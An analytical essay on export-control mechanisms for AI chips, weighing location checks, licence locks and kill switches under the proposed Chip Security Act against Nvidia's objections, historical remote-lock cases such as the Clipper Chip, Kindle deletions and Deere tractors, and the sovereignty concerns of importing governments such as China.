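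Fleet Intelligence combines signal delay with telemetry, the stream of readings a server sends about its own condition, to assess whether chips are at their authorised sites (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)). Signed proof requires a chip with a built-in key, such as the H100. If an older chip can't produce this proof, the operator would have to rely on evidence from the server around it, which is weaker.

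The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the estimated 140,000 smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Its use is good evidence that location checks work for operators who install the software willingly, but much weaker evidence about operators with something to hide. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement will start. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, and a front company can present itself as another kind of business. Because the requirement comes from a seller rather than a law, its force depends on Nvidia's willingness to turn away customers who refuse.

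### Whether reporting leads to stopping

Critics of location checks fear that once a chip has to report where it is, someone can later make it stop working. Their concern is concrete, because a licensing scheme needs a register of chips and their holders, a way for each chip to prove its identity, regular contact with each chip, and a lock, and location checks supply all of these except the lock. Campaigners say companies would share the location data only if there was a problem to report, but the June text lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip that the Act covers.

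Location checks could also create political pressure for a kill switch. If the checks worked, investigators would have a list of chips they knew were still running in the wrong country, and some legislators would want to turn them off. Foster already plans a licensing bill for the new year. Reporting requirements have already tightened, as Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for a whole class of customers in under a year.

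The campaigners' reply rests on the bill's text. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the wording is weaker. Under the June text, nothing in the Act may "be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. So Commerce would not have to require one, but it could still be allowed to. A prohibition could simply have said that "the Secretary may not require" such a mechanism.

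Whether Commerce would have the power to require remote disablement depends on the bill's study of further mechanisms. In May 2025 the case against the bill was strong. The original version required location checks at once and also laid out a path towards remote disablement. The study had to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a description that fits a kill switch, and Commerce then had to impose whatever it judged appropriate.

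Revisions have since removed most of that path. The July 2025 draft added the clause about kill switches, and by June 2026 the study no longer had to cover altering chips or checking workloads. But the study must still consider "any other method" that Commerce thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which could include a lock. Commerce may then require the improved mechanisms it has identified.

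A chipmaker would have a decent argument against using the catch-all to justify a lock. The study is meant to improve mechanisms that verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and the methods the Act lists all do that. A lock stops a chip without showing where it is. But the definition begins broadly, with any "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism", so a court could accept or reject the argument. An explicit ban would remove the doubt, but a later Congress could repeal it.

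The bill's history is stronger evidence against the slippery-slope argument than its wording is. Over thirteen months, legislators moved steadily away from a kill switch, and the unanimous committee vote came after that shift had begun. Location software also does little to make a secure lock easier to build, because a secure lock needs new circuits. The exception is Petrie's weaker firmware lock, which could be added to chips already in use. If location checks do lead to a shut-off, it will probably be a firmware lock like Petrie's, and it is more likely to come from a new law such as Foster's than from a regulation under the Chip Security Act.

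## The case against any remote control in chips

Nvidia says chips should never have the kind of control that Bill Foster's planned licensing bill would require. The company's chief security officer set out the objection in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*, the post responded both to American lawmakers who wanted such controls and to China's internet regulator, which had summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips.

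### One weakness in every chip

Nvidia argues that a remote control is a way into the chip that hackers and hostile governments would look for. Chips of the same model are alike, so an attack that worked on one would probably work on the rest. Engineers call this a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. They normally guard against it with several layers of protection, known as "defence in depth", so that no single flaw is fatal. When researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in common processors, companies and governments hurried to fix them. Nvidia considers a kill switch to be a flaw that the manufacturer adds on purpose.

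The post lists technologies where a failure would cause harm: CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, self-driving cars and supercomputers. It adds that trust in American technology would suffer. That could happen without a hack, since buyers might avoid a chip because someone else could turn it off.

The list is broader than the proposals. Petrie's locks are for AI accelerators, and the June text of the Chip Security Act covers only data-centre chips going abroad, so neither would affect the processor inside a scanner or a games console. But a hospital may also rely on software that runs in a data centre, and a shutdown there would affect its patients too.

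Nvidia also writes mostly about secret switches, which work without the user's knowledge. Offline licensing isn't secret, because the owner has to keep applying for licences. The argument about a single point of failure still applies to it, though Nvidia overstates the point when it calls such controls "always a bad idea". Nvidia already holds the key that signs firmware for its chips, and a thief who had it could sign malicious firmware that the chips would accept. Two safeguards limit that danger, neither of which a licence lock would have: chips keep running if Nvidia loses the key, and data-centre operators ordinarily choose when to install an update.

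### Optional software and hardwired control

Nvidia accepts remote functions that are optional and controlled by the user. Some people had compared a GPU kill switch to the phone features that find or erase a lost handset, and Nvidia replied that those features meet both conditions, as does its own diagnostic and monitoring software. It called a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

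This treats two separate questions as one: whether the owner has a choice, and whether anyone can undo the control later. Nvidia first announced its Fleet Intelligence software under a headline beginning "Opt-In", but the software is now compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. The Commerce Department also uses its records in audits, according to Stanciuc. Nvidia's distinction now holds only in that Fleet Intelligence reports on chips without disabling them, and that Nvidia could change or withdraw it.

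The owner couldn't refuse Petrie's firmware lock, but the manufacturer could repair or remove it with an update. Nvidia's complaint about permanence applies fully only to locks built into the silicon, which are also the most likely to withstand tampering by a hostile owner.

### The Clipper Chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an American attempt in the 1990s to build government access into encrypted telephones. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that scrambled calls between two ordinary phones. A government briefing in the archive of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 1993) put AT&T's expected output at 10,000 devices by April 1993. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials feared criminals would use the devices to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded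 AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a large number. The Clinton administration publicly proposed the system on 16 April 1993, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024).

The system used key escrow, which means leaving a copy of a secret key with a third party. It worked like this:

1. Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government kept a copy in two halves, one with each of two agencies.
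2. At the start of a call, the phones agreed on a temporary key for that call. The chip encrypted a copy of it with the permanent key and sent it along with the call.
3. Police with legal authority could record the call, obtain both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen.

According to EPIC's timeline, the agencies were the Treasury and NIST, the federal standards institute, and the White House formally adopted Clipper on 4 February 1994.

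No law made Americans use the Clipper encryption chip. The US government's leverage came from export rules, which treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies that built in Clipper could sell strong encryption abroad, while others would struggle to get a licence. CNAS's 2024 proposal for AI chips similarly offered access to export markets in return for security features.

Critics asked why criminals would buy a phone that the government had said it could decrypt, and why anyone should trust a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories, showed that people could use Clipper's encryption while denying the government access. The flaw he found did not let strangers listen to users' calls, though Nvidia describes Clipper's flaws as openings for "malicious parties". His finding is better evidence that owners can defeat a control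 than that outsiders can use one against them.

Clipper also failed commercially. The AT&T device cost more than $1,000, and its only major customer was the government, which left most of its units unopened in storage for over ten years, according to Blaze's notes to a photograph, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. By then software could encrypt at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware, and the growing store of keys would have been an attractive target.

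The policy of key escrow outlasted the Clipper chip. In July 1996 the White House proposed "key recovery", under which trusted private companies could hold the keys. That October it offered to let companies export somewhat stronger encryption for two years if they committed to building key recovery into future products. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop it, though it is unclear how many intended to follow through. In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support it. The digital-rights group EFF considers Clipper dead by 1996, while others put the end of key escrow as late as 2000, by which time the government had relaxed the export rules.

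Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven participants in 2021 and concluded that industry's warning was the decisive factor: foreigners wouldn't buy products if Americans held the keys. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". None of the eleven thought Blaze's discovery had been decisive. They were recalling events from more than twenty years earlier, but the former officials among them had little reason to exaggerate the influence of the companies that had defeated them.

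That history only partly supports Nvidia's claim about trust. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's warning about lost sales. He thought that escrow might have sold abroad if, for instance, Turkey had held the keys to products sold there. So Clipper shows that such a warning can defeat a policy, but not that the warning was correct. Buyers also had plenty of alternatives in 1993, when a software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. Buyers of advanced AI chips have far fewer, so American firms would probably lose fewer sales to distrust at first, and more as foreign chips improved.

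### The cryptographers' argument

In 2015 the heads of the FBI and the British government were again asking for access to encrypted data. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts replied, many of whom, Blaze among them, had written a report against key escrow in 1997. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, gave three technical reasons why such access would make everyone less safe:

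- It would reverse good practice. Modern systems delete keys straight after use, so that a later theft reveals nothing about earlier messages.
- It would add complexity, and each new feature can interact with others to create weaknesses. Secret use would make those weaknesses harder to find by testing.
- It would create concentrated targets. Anyone who stole the authorities' keys would have the authorities' access.

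The first reason doesn't apply to a licence lock. Clipper's escrowed keys could decrypt secrets, including calls recorded years earlier, but a licence signature only authorises a chip to run. The second applies less than it did to encryption, since a few chip firms would build the lock rather than hundreds of thousands of software developers, and every owner would test it openly with each renewal. Abelson and colleagues also asked that anyone proposing such access first publish technical requirements for others to examine. Petrie's published designs meet much of that demand for chips.

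The third reason applies fully, because both systems concentrate power in whoever holds the keys. The harm takes a different form, however:

| | Clipper's escrowed keys | Keys that sign chip licences |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies them | The thief can read private calls, past and future | The thief can keep locked chips running, but can't stop anyone's |
| Someone destroys them | Police lose access and the phones still work | Chips stop when their licences run out |
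| The holder misuses them | The victim may never know | The victim's chips stop, which the victim will notice |
| Repair afterwards | Nobody can make a secret private again | New licences restart the chips, if the keys survive |

Banks and governments often protect valuable keys by keeping them offline or dividing them among several people. Abelson and colleagues thought this impractical for police access, because investigators wanted data quickly. Chip licences are less urgent, since owners know days ahead when they will need the next one. With Petrie's firmware lock, the key holder could sign a batch of licences once a week on a machine that never connected to the internet.

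The embedded design makes that much harder, because each security block needs a licence of its own. In one calculation Petrie assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks on each, and two licences a day for every block. That makes

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 billion signatures a day

or about 23,000 a second. Automated machines would have to use the keys continuously. The design that best protects the lock in the chip therefore makes the signing keys harder to protect.

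### Redundant blocks and the keys behind them

Petrie answers the charge of a single point of failure by pointing to the redundancy of the embedded blocks. That redundancy makes the kill switch harder to bypass, but Nvidia's main worry is that chips will stop when they shouldn't. Redundant blocks don't help with that because they all depend on licences from the same key holder, so the single point of failure is now the signing keys rather than the chip.

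Petrie recognises the danger and aims for a design in which nobody can use the blocks to stop lawful work, copy data or alter results. Good circuits can achieve part of that, but the rest depends on what happens to the keys.

A thief who stole the private key used to license chips could license smuggled ones. Hospitals and other lawful users would notice nothing, because their chips would keep working. But the theft would undermine export enforcement, and could leave it weaker than if the lock had never existed. If governments had allowed more sales abroad because they trusted the lock, they would lose control of those extra chips. Petrie would build the matching public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody could change it, accidentally or deliberately. That would make it difficult or impossible to replace a compromised key on chips already sold. Petrie suggests using different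 keys for different batches, so that with ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock only a tenth of the chips.

Losing the private key would be much closer to the disaster Nvidia describes, because every chip would stop as its licence ran out. Because the public key is fixed in the circuit, replacement keys might never restart them. An intruder in one data centre can already turn off its machines, but a failure at the key holder could stop every data centre at once. Petrie's backup copies reduce this risk, but each is another copy that could be stolen.

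Remote control can be misused without a break-in. A corrupt employee could quietly license smuggled chips, and a key holder could refuse to renew a lawful customer's licences while blaming a technical fault. The customer would soon know that the chips had stopped but might not be able to show why. Petrie treats how to decide on licences as outside the paper's scope, so the design offers no protection against a key holder who makes bad decisions.

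Dividing the power to sign licences among several key holders creates a trade-off between preventing theft and preventing a shutdown. If any *k* of *n* holders can together issue a licence, a thief needs *k* holders' keys, but *n* − *k* + 1 holders can stop every chip by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. With five holders and a threshold of three, both numbers are three. If all five must sign, a thief needs all five keys, but a single holder can stop every chip. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a given number of holders, making theft harder makes a shutdown easier. A threshold near the middle seems sensible when both failures would be serious.

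### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because a chip that someone else can disable is harder to sell. It told investors to expect no revenue from China, yet it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the chief executive told senators that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology, a principle that also favors Nvidia's sales. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said in his statement that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

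Nvidia shares its customers' interest in reliability, since both would suffer if lawful chips stopped working. Its interests are less aligned with the government's on smuggling, because Nvidia has usually already been paid for a chip that ends up in China.

Trade groups have extended the argument about trust from kill switches to location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that unproven security features could damage "global trust in American semiconductor technologies", NBC News reported. The technology trade group ITI (2025) told Congress that the Chip Security Act would let Chinese firms advertise their chips as "tracking-free". Nvidia has since made tracking compulsory for some foreign customers, which suggests it doesn't expect tracking alone to drive them away. But it announced the requirement the day before Huang faced Congress, so it may have judged that refusing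 would hurt it more politically than tracking would hurt its business.

Supporters can have a commercial interest too. GeoComply, whose business is checking where people and devices are, signed a letter backing the Act in June 2026. According to Baker, Microsoft led the lobbying against key escrow in the 1990s, often through trade associations and by supporting civil-liberties groups. One of the fifteen signatories of *Keys under doormats* worked for Microsoft, although most were academics. Blaze's 1994 finding went against the interest of his employer, AT&T, the only company selling a full product based on Clipper. Some AT&T executives couldn't see why anyone would publish the finding, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended publishing it.

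## The objection from ownership, and when buyers have accepted a remote lock

Defenders of ownership object even to a lock that never fails and can't be hacked, because it leaves someone else in control of a machine after its buyer has paid for it. They hold that a sale should end the seller's control, and that anyone who keeps power over other people's machines for one purpose will eventually use it for another.

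### What a sale is supposed to end

Perzanowski and Hoofnagle (2017), in *What We Buy When We Buy Now*, start from the traditional right of owners to keep their personal property for as long as they choose. A private company can't take it back for its own benefit without their consent. To test whether people expect the same right when they buy online, the two law professors built a fictitious shop with the usual "Buy Now" button and surveyed nearly 1,300 consumers, as Perzanowski recounts in Zócalo Public Square's *Why Not to Trust “Buy Now” Buttons*.

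In a survey by Perzanowski and Hoofnagle, a sizable share of respondents wrongly believed that they could keep, lend, resell and bequeath the digital books, music and films they bought, and many said they would pay more for those rights. Respondents also said that without such rights they would turn to streaming services or to BitTorrent, a file-sharing system much used for piracy. Survey answers are a weak guide to behaviour, but buyers of locked chips would face much the same choice between renting openly and getting round the lock.

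Manne and Turkewitz (2017), in *Understanding ownership and property in the Digital Age*, call the professors' thesis simplistic and complain that the professors never ask what owning something means. The complaint has merit, since many people own property subject to someone else's rights, such as a mortgaged house. A company could knowingly buy a chip that needs a weekly licence, and pay less for it. The objection from ownership is stronger when the seller hides the lock or adds it after the sale.

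The worry that a remote lock's purpose will change doesn't depend on any theory of property. In the EchoStar case, a court found a new use for a link that the company had kept for software updates. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, gave a technical reason for distrust in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*. He argued that nobody knows how to make a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody disapproves of, so in practice regulators would get a computer that spies on its owner. Petrie's lock largely avoids this problem because it stops every program. The FlexHEG processor, which would allow some training runs and forbid others, is closer to what Doctorow feared, although its designers want everyone to be able to inspect it.

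### Books, home hubs and thermostats

In July 2009 Amazon deleted George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from the Kindle e-readers of customers who had bought them. The deletion affected fewer than 2,000 Kindles, according to later court papers. Amazon said the publisher that supplied the books didn't own the rights, according to eWeek's *Amazon Offers Refund for Deleted Copies of Orwell Novels*, and it refunded the buyers. The refund didn't satisfy Justin Gawronski, a high-school student who had made notes in his deleted copy. Within a week Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles", in an apology that Willison (2009) reproduced. Amazon later offered buyers a choice between $30 and having the book restored with their notes.

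Amazon settled Gawronski's lawsuit for $150,000 and promised not to delete customers' books again unless the buyer agreed or hadn't paid, the file contained malicious code, or a court or regulator ordered it. Amazon kept the ability to delete books but could use it for fewer purposes. The exception for court and regulatory orders is the one a government would need to stop AI chips.

The Kindle case resembles chip smuggling in that Amazon was withdrawing copies that nobody had been entitled to sell, just as a licence lock might stop chips that nobody had been entitled to export. But Amazon's customers had bought their copies in good faith, and they didn't accept the deletion even though Amazon had a lawful reason and gave refunds. Some buyers of diverted chips will also have bought in good faith.

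Revolv sold a $299 hub for controlling a home's lights, locks and thermostats. The hub came with a "lifetime subscription", according to Perzanowski's *FTC's Revolv investigation*. Nest, a sister company of Google, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016 it announced that hubs already in people's homes would stop working on 15 May. In a letter printed by The Next Web, the founders told customers they couldn't spare the resources to keep the service going. Kit Walsh of EFF, quoted by the blogger Michael Tsai, called the shutdown a "terrible precedent" for a company that hoped to sell self-driving cars and medical devices.

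Nest at first offered to consider complaints case by case, but within a couple of weeks it was giving full refunds. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, investigated and closed the case in July without taking action. Its closing letter (FTC, 2016) cited the refunds and the limited number of hubs sold, and gave 19 June as the date the service actually ended. FTC staff had worried that buyers wouldn't expect the maker to make the hubs useless and couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss. A licensed chip would depend on its key holder much as the hub depended on an online service, and the key holder, too, might come under new management with other priorities.

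In a milder case, the utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 Colorado households out of their own thermostats for several hours on 30 August 2022, during a heatwave and after an unexpected outage at Pueblo. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes one thermostat stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some customers reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. All the affected households had joined a voluntary scheme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy Customers Lose Control of Thermostat* (2022) reports that the scheme had roughly 45,600 members in total.

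Customers had been able to override the company's settings throughout the previous six years, so for many of them this was the first sign that they might not always be able to. One told Denver7 that he had no idea Xcel could lock him out. The station found dozens of complaints on social media, a small number among 22,000 households. They are still informative because Xcel, the payment and the stated purpose were the same as before, while the override was gone and the weather was unusually uncomfortable.

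### Repair locks on tractors

The dispute over John Deere's tractors has lasted longer and cost more. Modern tractors need software to diagnose and clear faults. In its complaint, the FTC accused Deere of giving the full version of its repair tool to authorised dealers but not to farmers or independent mechanics, according to Raza's *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (2026). American farmers were complaining about repairs, although someone with the right access can also disable Deere machines remotely, as happened to stolen ones in the Ukraine war. A tractor that its owner can't fix in planting season is almost as useless as one that has been switched off remotely. Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, put the cost of fixing broken Deere machines at hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to an NBC report quoted in Farm Policy News' *Deere Must Face FTC Right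 to Repair Lawsuit, Judge Rules* (2025).

Farmers filed class actions against Deere first, and in 2022 a federal court in Illinois combined 18 of them. The FTC and five states brought a separate antitrust case in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration continued it, and in June 2025 a judge refused to dismiss it, as 404 Media's *John Deere Must Face FTC Lawsuit Over Its Tractor Repair Monopoly* reported. Deere called the case baseless and argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs because it didn't directly provide them.

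Deere settled both disputes in 2026. In April it agreed to pay farmers $99 million, with no finding of wrongdoing, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere to pay $99m in right-to-repair settlement, amid ongoing FTC litigation* (2026). A judge gave preliminary approval in May. In July Deere agreed with the FTC and the states to give farmers and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers for ten years. They would get each new tool once more than half of the dealers had it, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026). Deere would also pay the states $1 million, and its dealers couldn't retaliate against people who did their own repairs.

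The July settlement needed a judge's approval to take effect, and the FTC's page still lists the case as pending. The settlement would give more people access to the dealers' tools without removing the software from the tractors. Separate copyright exemptions for repair hadn't given farmers those tools. The litigation took four years to get this far, which suggests that buyers who dislike a maker's control can keep buying from that maker for a long time while they fight that control.

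### Phones that their owners can lock

Phones are the best-known example of a kill switch that people accept. An activation lock lets the owner disable a stolen phone remotely so that a thief can't set it up for someone else. Apple introduced one as an option in September 2013 and turned it on by default a year later. In May 2014 Minnesota became the first state to require such a feature. The law only required phone makers to offer the lock, which the rightful owner could reverse, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*.

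California went further that August and required makers to turn the lock on by default. EFF was among the law's critics. Owners could still switch the lock off, as long as someone had told them what it was for (Morgan Lewis, *California's New Kill Switch Law Targets Smartphone Thieves*, 2014).

Thefts began to fall before either state's requirement applied in July 2015, so the requirements don't explain the first drop. San Francisco recorded 27% fewer phone robberies in 2014, and 40% fewer iPhone robberies, according to The Jordan Times' *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft*. Across the United States, survey estimates of stolen smartphones rose from 1.6 million in 2012 to 3.1 million in 2013, then fell to 2.1 million in 2014. Consumer Reports (2015), which ran the surveys, warned that a slight change of method could account for some of the 2014 drop. Prosecutors had been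 demanding locks since 2013, so the threat of legislation may have led manufacturers to add them sooner. Later comparisons between states can't show whether the laws reduced theft, because the big manufacturers applied California's rule nationwide.

The evidence for the lock itself is better. In the first five months of 2014, iPhone thefts in New York fell by 17% while thefts of Samsung phones, which had no comparable lock until April, rose by 51%, according to a Register report that MacSurfer carried. A general decline in crime is unlikely to explain these opposite changes. The figures also suggest that some thieves switched to Samsung phones. Total thefts of the two brands would have fallen only if thieves had previously taken more than three iPhones for every Samsung phone.

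Results elsewhere were more mixed. After Apple introduced its lock, iPhone thefts fell by 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin but rose by 32% in Seattle, according to police data reported in 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*. In San Francisco, smartphone robberies fell by 22% between 2015 and 2016, but overall larceny also fell by 8%, so wider trends might explain about a third of the decline in robberies. In *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, Farrell (2015) noted that reliable figures on phone theft were scarce and predicted that reversible switches would run into the same problems as earlier attempts to block stolen phones.

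Much of that warning later proved true in London. Reported thefts there rose from 64,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024, years after such locks had become standard, and police estimated that 78% of stolen phones later connected to networks abroad (BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*). Thefts then fell to 71,867 in 2025, and in the first eight months of 2026 they were 19% lower than in the same months of 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) partly credits stronger security that Apple introduced in 2026. But the decline began the year before, during a large police campaign, so the new security can't have started it.

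Activation locks probably deterred some theft for a year or two, but they haven't ended it. Owners keep them anyway, because the lock is almost no burden and they decide when to use it. Many may never have changed the default setting, so their acceptance doesn't prove enthusiasm. British MPs proposed that phone companies should block stolen handsets themselves, which would have moved the decision from the owner to the company. Apple said it was considering remote blocking but had "concerns" about the wider effects on privacy and security (The National, 2025).

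### Cars that lenders can stop

A starter-interrupt device is a remote lock that a lender controls. The lender has it fitted to a car bought on credit, usually when the buyer has a poor credit record, and can then stop the engine from starting if a payment is late. The borrower may get a loan that no lender would otherwise offer.

Lenders have misused the device. In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, sued a loan company called USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled borrowers' cars at least 7,500 times, including when the borrowers weren't in default. California had already restricted use of the device in 2012 for dealers who lend to their own customers. Those dealers must disclose the device in writing and give a final warning at least 48 hours before shutting off the car. In an emergency the borrower must be able to start the car for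 at least 24 hours after the dealer first disables it.

Such devices are troubling even when the debt is real, because automated enforcement can replace legal process, and people's rights may in effect disappear with it (Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski, *The Tethered Economy*, 2019). A borrower who disputes a debt would normally want the dispute settled before losing the car. With a remote switch, the borrower loses the car first and has to argue the case without a car to drive to work. If a regulator refused to license a chip, its owner would likewise have to contest the decision without being able to use the chip.

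### Where AI chips fall

These six well-known cases are not a representative sample, because disputes over locks get reported while locks that bother nobody leave little record. The cases can show which features provoked objections, but not how often buyers object.

| Case | Who holds the control | Did buyers know? | What buyers gain | Is there an override? | Did the purpose stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
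| Kindle books | Amazon | Apparently few did | A refund | No | No |
| Revolv hubs | Nest, which bought the maker | No | A refund | No | No |
| Colorado thermostats | Xcel | Some did | $100, then $25 a year | Usually, but not that day | Yes |
| Deere tractors | Deere and its dealers | Increasingly, as complaints spread | Little, on the FTC's account | Only through a dealer | Disputed |
| Phone locks | The owner | Mostly | Some protection from theft | Yes | So far |
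| Starter-interrupt devices | The lender | In writing, where the law requires it | A loan | For emergencies, in California | Mostly, apart from wrongful shutdowns |
| Licence lock on AI chips | A regulator or treaty body | Yes, unless it arrives in an update | Perhaps easier access to chips | No | Proposals differ |

A licence lock does best on disclosure. Buyers would notice a lock that needs a new permission every week, and could refuse the chip if they objected. The exception is a firmware lock added to chips already sold, as Petrie suggested. The owners would be much like Revolv's customers, because the terms for a working machine would have changed after they paid for it.

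The benefit to buyers is less certain. The easier exports that CNAS proposed might be very valuable to a firm that otherwise couldn't buy advanced chips at all. The bargain would resemble a starter-interrupt loan, which a borrower accepts because there is no other way to get a car. Both arrangements are fragile because people who accept a lock for lack of an alternative don't necessarily believe that whoever controls it has a right to do so, and they would have every reason to leave when another supplier appeared.

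An override that owners could use at will would defeat the purpose, because smugglers would use it too. California's rule for cars suggests a compromise, a fixed emergency allowance that the owner can use only once. On a chip, this would weaken enforcement only slightly, since a diverted chip would run for only that much longer. It would also give an honest owner time to appeal, which Kindle and Revolv customers had no technical means of getting.

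Advocates may find the lock's purpose the hardest point to settle, because a lock sold to buyers as export enforcement could also be used to impose a general pause. In its settlement, Amazon promised to limit its own use of such a power but left room for orders from courts and regulators. A government that held the key would have to promise to limit its own use, and a later government could undo that promise.

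The strongest reason to doubt these comparisons is that most advanced AI chips go to large firms with lawyers, who read the terms and can bargain over them. Perzanowski and Hoofnagle's evidence about misled shoppers hardly applies to a cloud company that spends billions of dollars on hardware. Such a company could demand notice before a shutdown or compensation for a mistaken one. It could also lease the chips, which would make clear that it did not own them.

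Deere's customers are the closest comparison, because farms are businesses that buy expensive machines and lose money when the machines are idle. They knew about the restriction and still objected to it. They had much less bargaining power than a large cloud company, though, and a better contract might have made their lawsuit unnecessary. A chip buyer's contract, however, would be with the seller, while the key might belong to a government that isn't a party to it. Nvidia could promise a customer in Malaysia prompt repairs and generous refunds, but it couldn't promise that the US government would renew the licence.

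## Why governments object to a switch held by someone else

If the US government refused to renew a Malaysian company's chip licences, the company could appeal to its own government, but Malaysia couldn't sign new ones either. Governments that import chips therefore have their own objection, about power between states. If a country's banks, hospitals and ministries run on machines that another country can stop, the other country has leverage over it, even if it never stops them.

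### Leverage without a shutdown

Suppose the key holder makes a demand, and the importing country thinks that refusing carries a probability *p* of a shutdown that would cost it *L*. Giving in is then cheaper whenever the demand costs less than *pL*. With a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss, the country would do better to accept any demand that cost it less than

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

The chips would keep running throughout, and outsiders would see an ordinary negotiation. A promise never to use the switch would lower *p*, but a later government might break it.

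The United States can already put pressure on these countries by refusing to sell them more chips, but a licence lock would work much faster. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles about every ten months, so a country that had kept pace and then lost access to new chips would, ten months later, have about half the computing power it would otherwise have had. If the key holder stopped renewing week-long licences, the country would have none within a week, far too little time to find another supplier.

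A shutdown would also hurt the key holder, because other customers would see it and start looking for alternatives. That risk restrains the key holder in normal times, but probably less so in a war or crisis, when an importing country would need its machines most.

Ansari lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to governing AI through its hardware, alongside more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites. A treaty that relies on locked chips can work only if governments allow those chips into their countries.

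### China and the H20

China raised the objection before anyone had built such a lock. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The United States had blocked H20 sales in April and agreed only in July to let them resume.

The regulator alleged that the H20 could be tracked and disabled remotely. It cited unnamed security experts in the United States and demanded documents from Nvidia, which denied the accusation. No public evidence supported the claim, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*.

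The suspicion was plausible. The original version of the Chip Security Act, then before Congress, called for a study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips. The H20 is closely related to the H100, and Petrie had argued in 2024 that new firmware could add a lock to chips already sold. But a published proposal doesn't show that Nvidia had built a lock.

Over the following months, Chinese authorities put more pressure on companies not to buy:

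- In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had urged firms to avoid the H20, especially for government and national-security work.
- In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.
- In November Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips.

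These reports, and later ones about a partial reopening, relied mostly on unnamed sources. In December 2025 the United States agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let it in. Two weeks later Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand, mainly for three big internet companies.

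Nvidia's Chinese business has since shrunk from an average of more than $4 billion a quarter in the year to January 2025 to $2.4 billion in its latest quarter. American export limits account for part of the fall, so the figures don't measure the effect of China's warnings.

Beijing would discourage purchases of foreign chips whether it feared a back door or wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, but it would make different exceptions in each case. If officials mainly feared a back door, they should have worried at least as much about the H200 as about the H20, because both are Nvidia chips from the same family of designs and the H200 would do more valuable work. If officials mainly wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, they would reject chips that domestic firms could match and admit chips that those firms couldn't.

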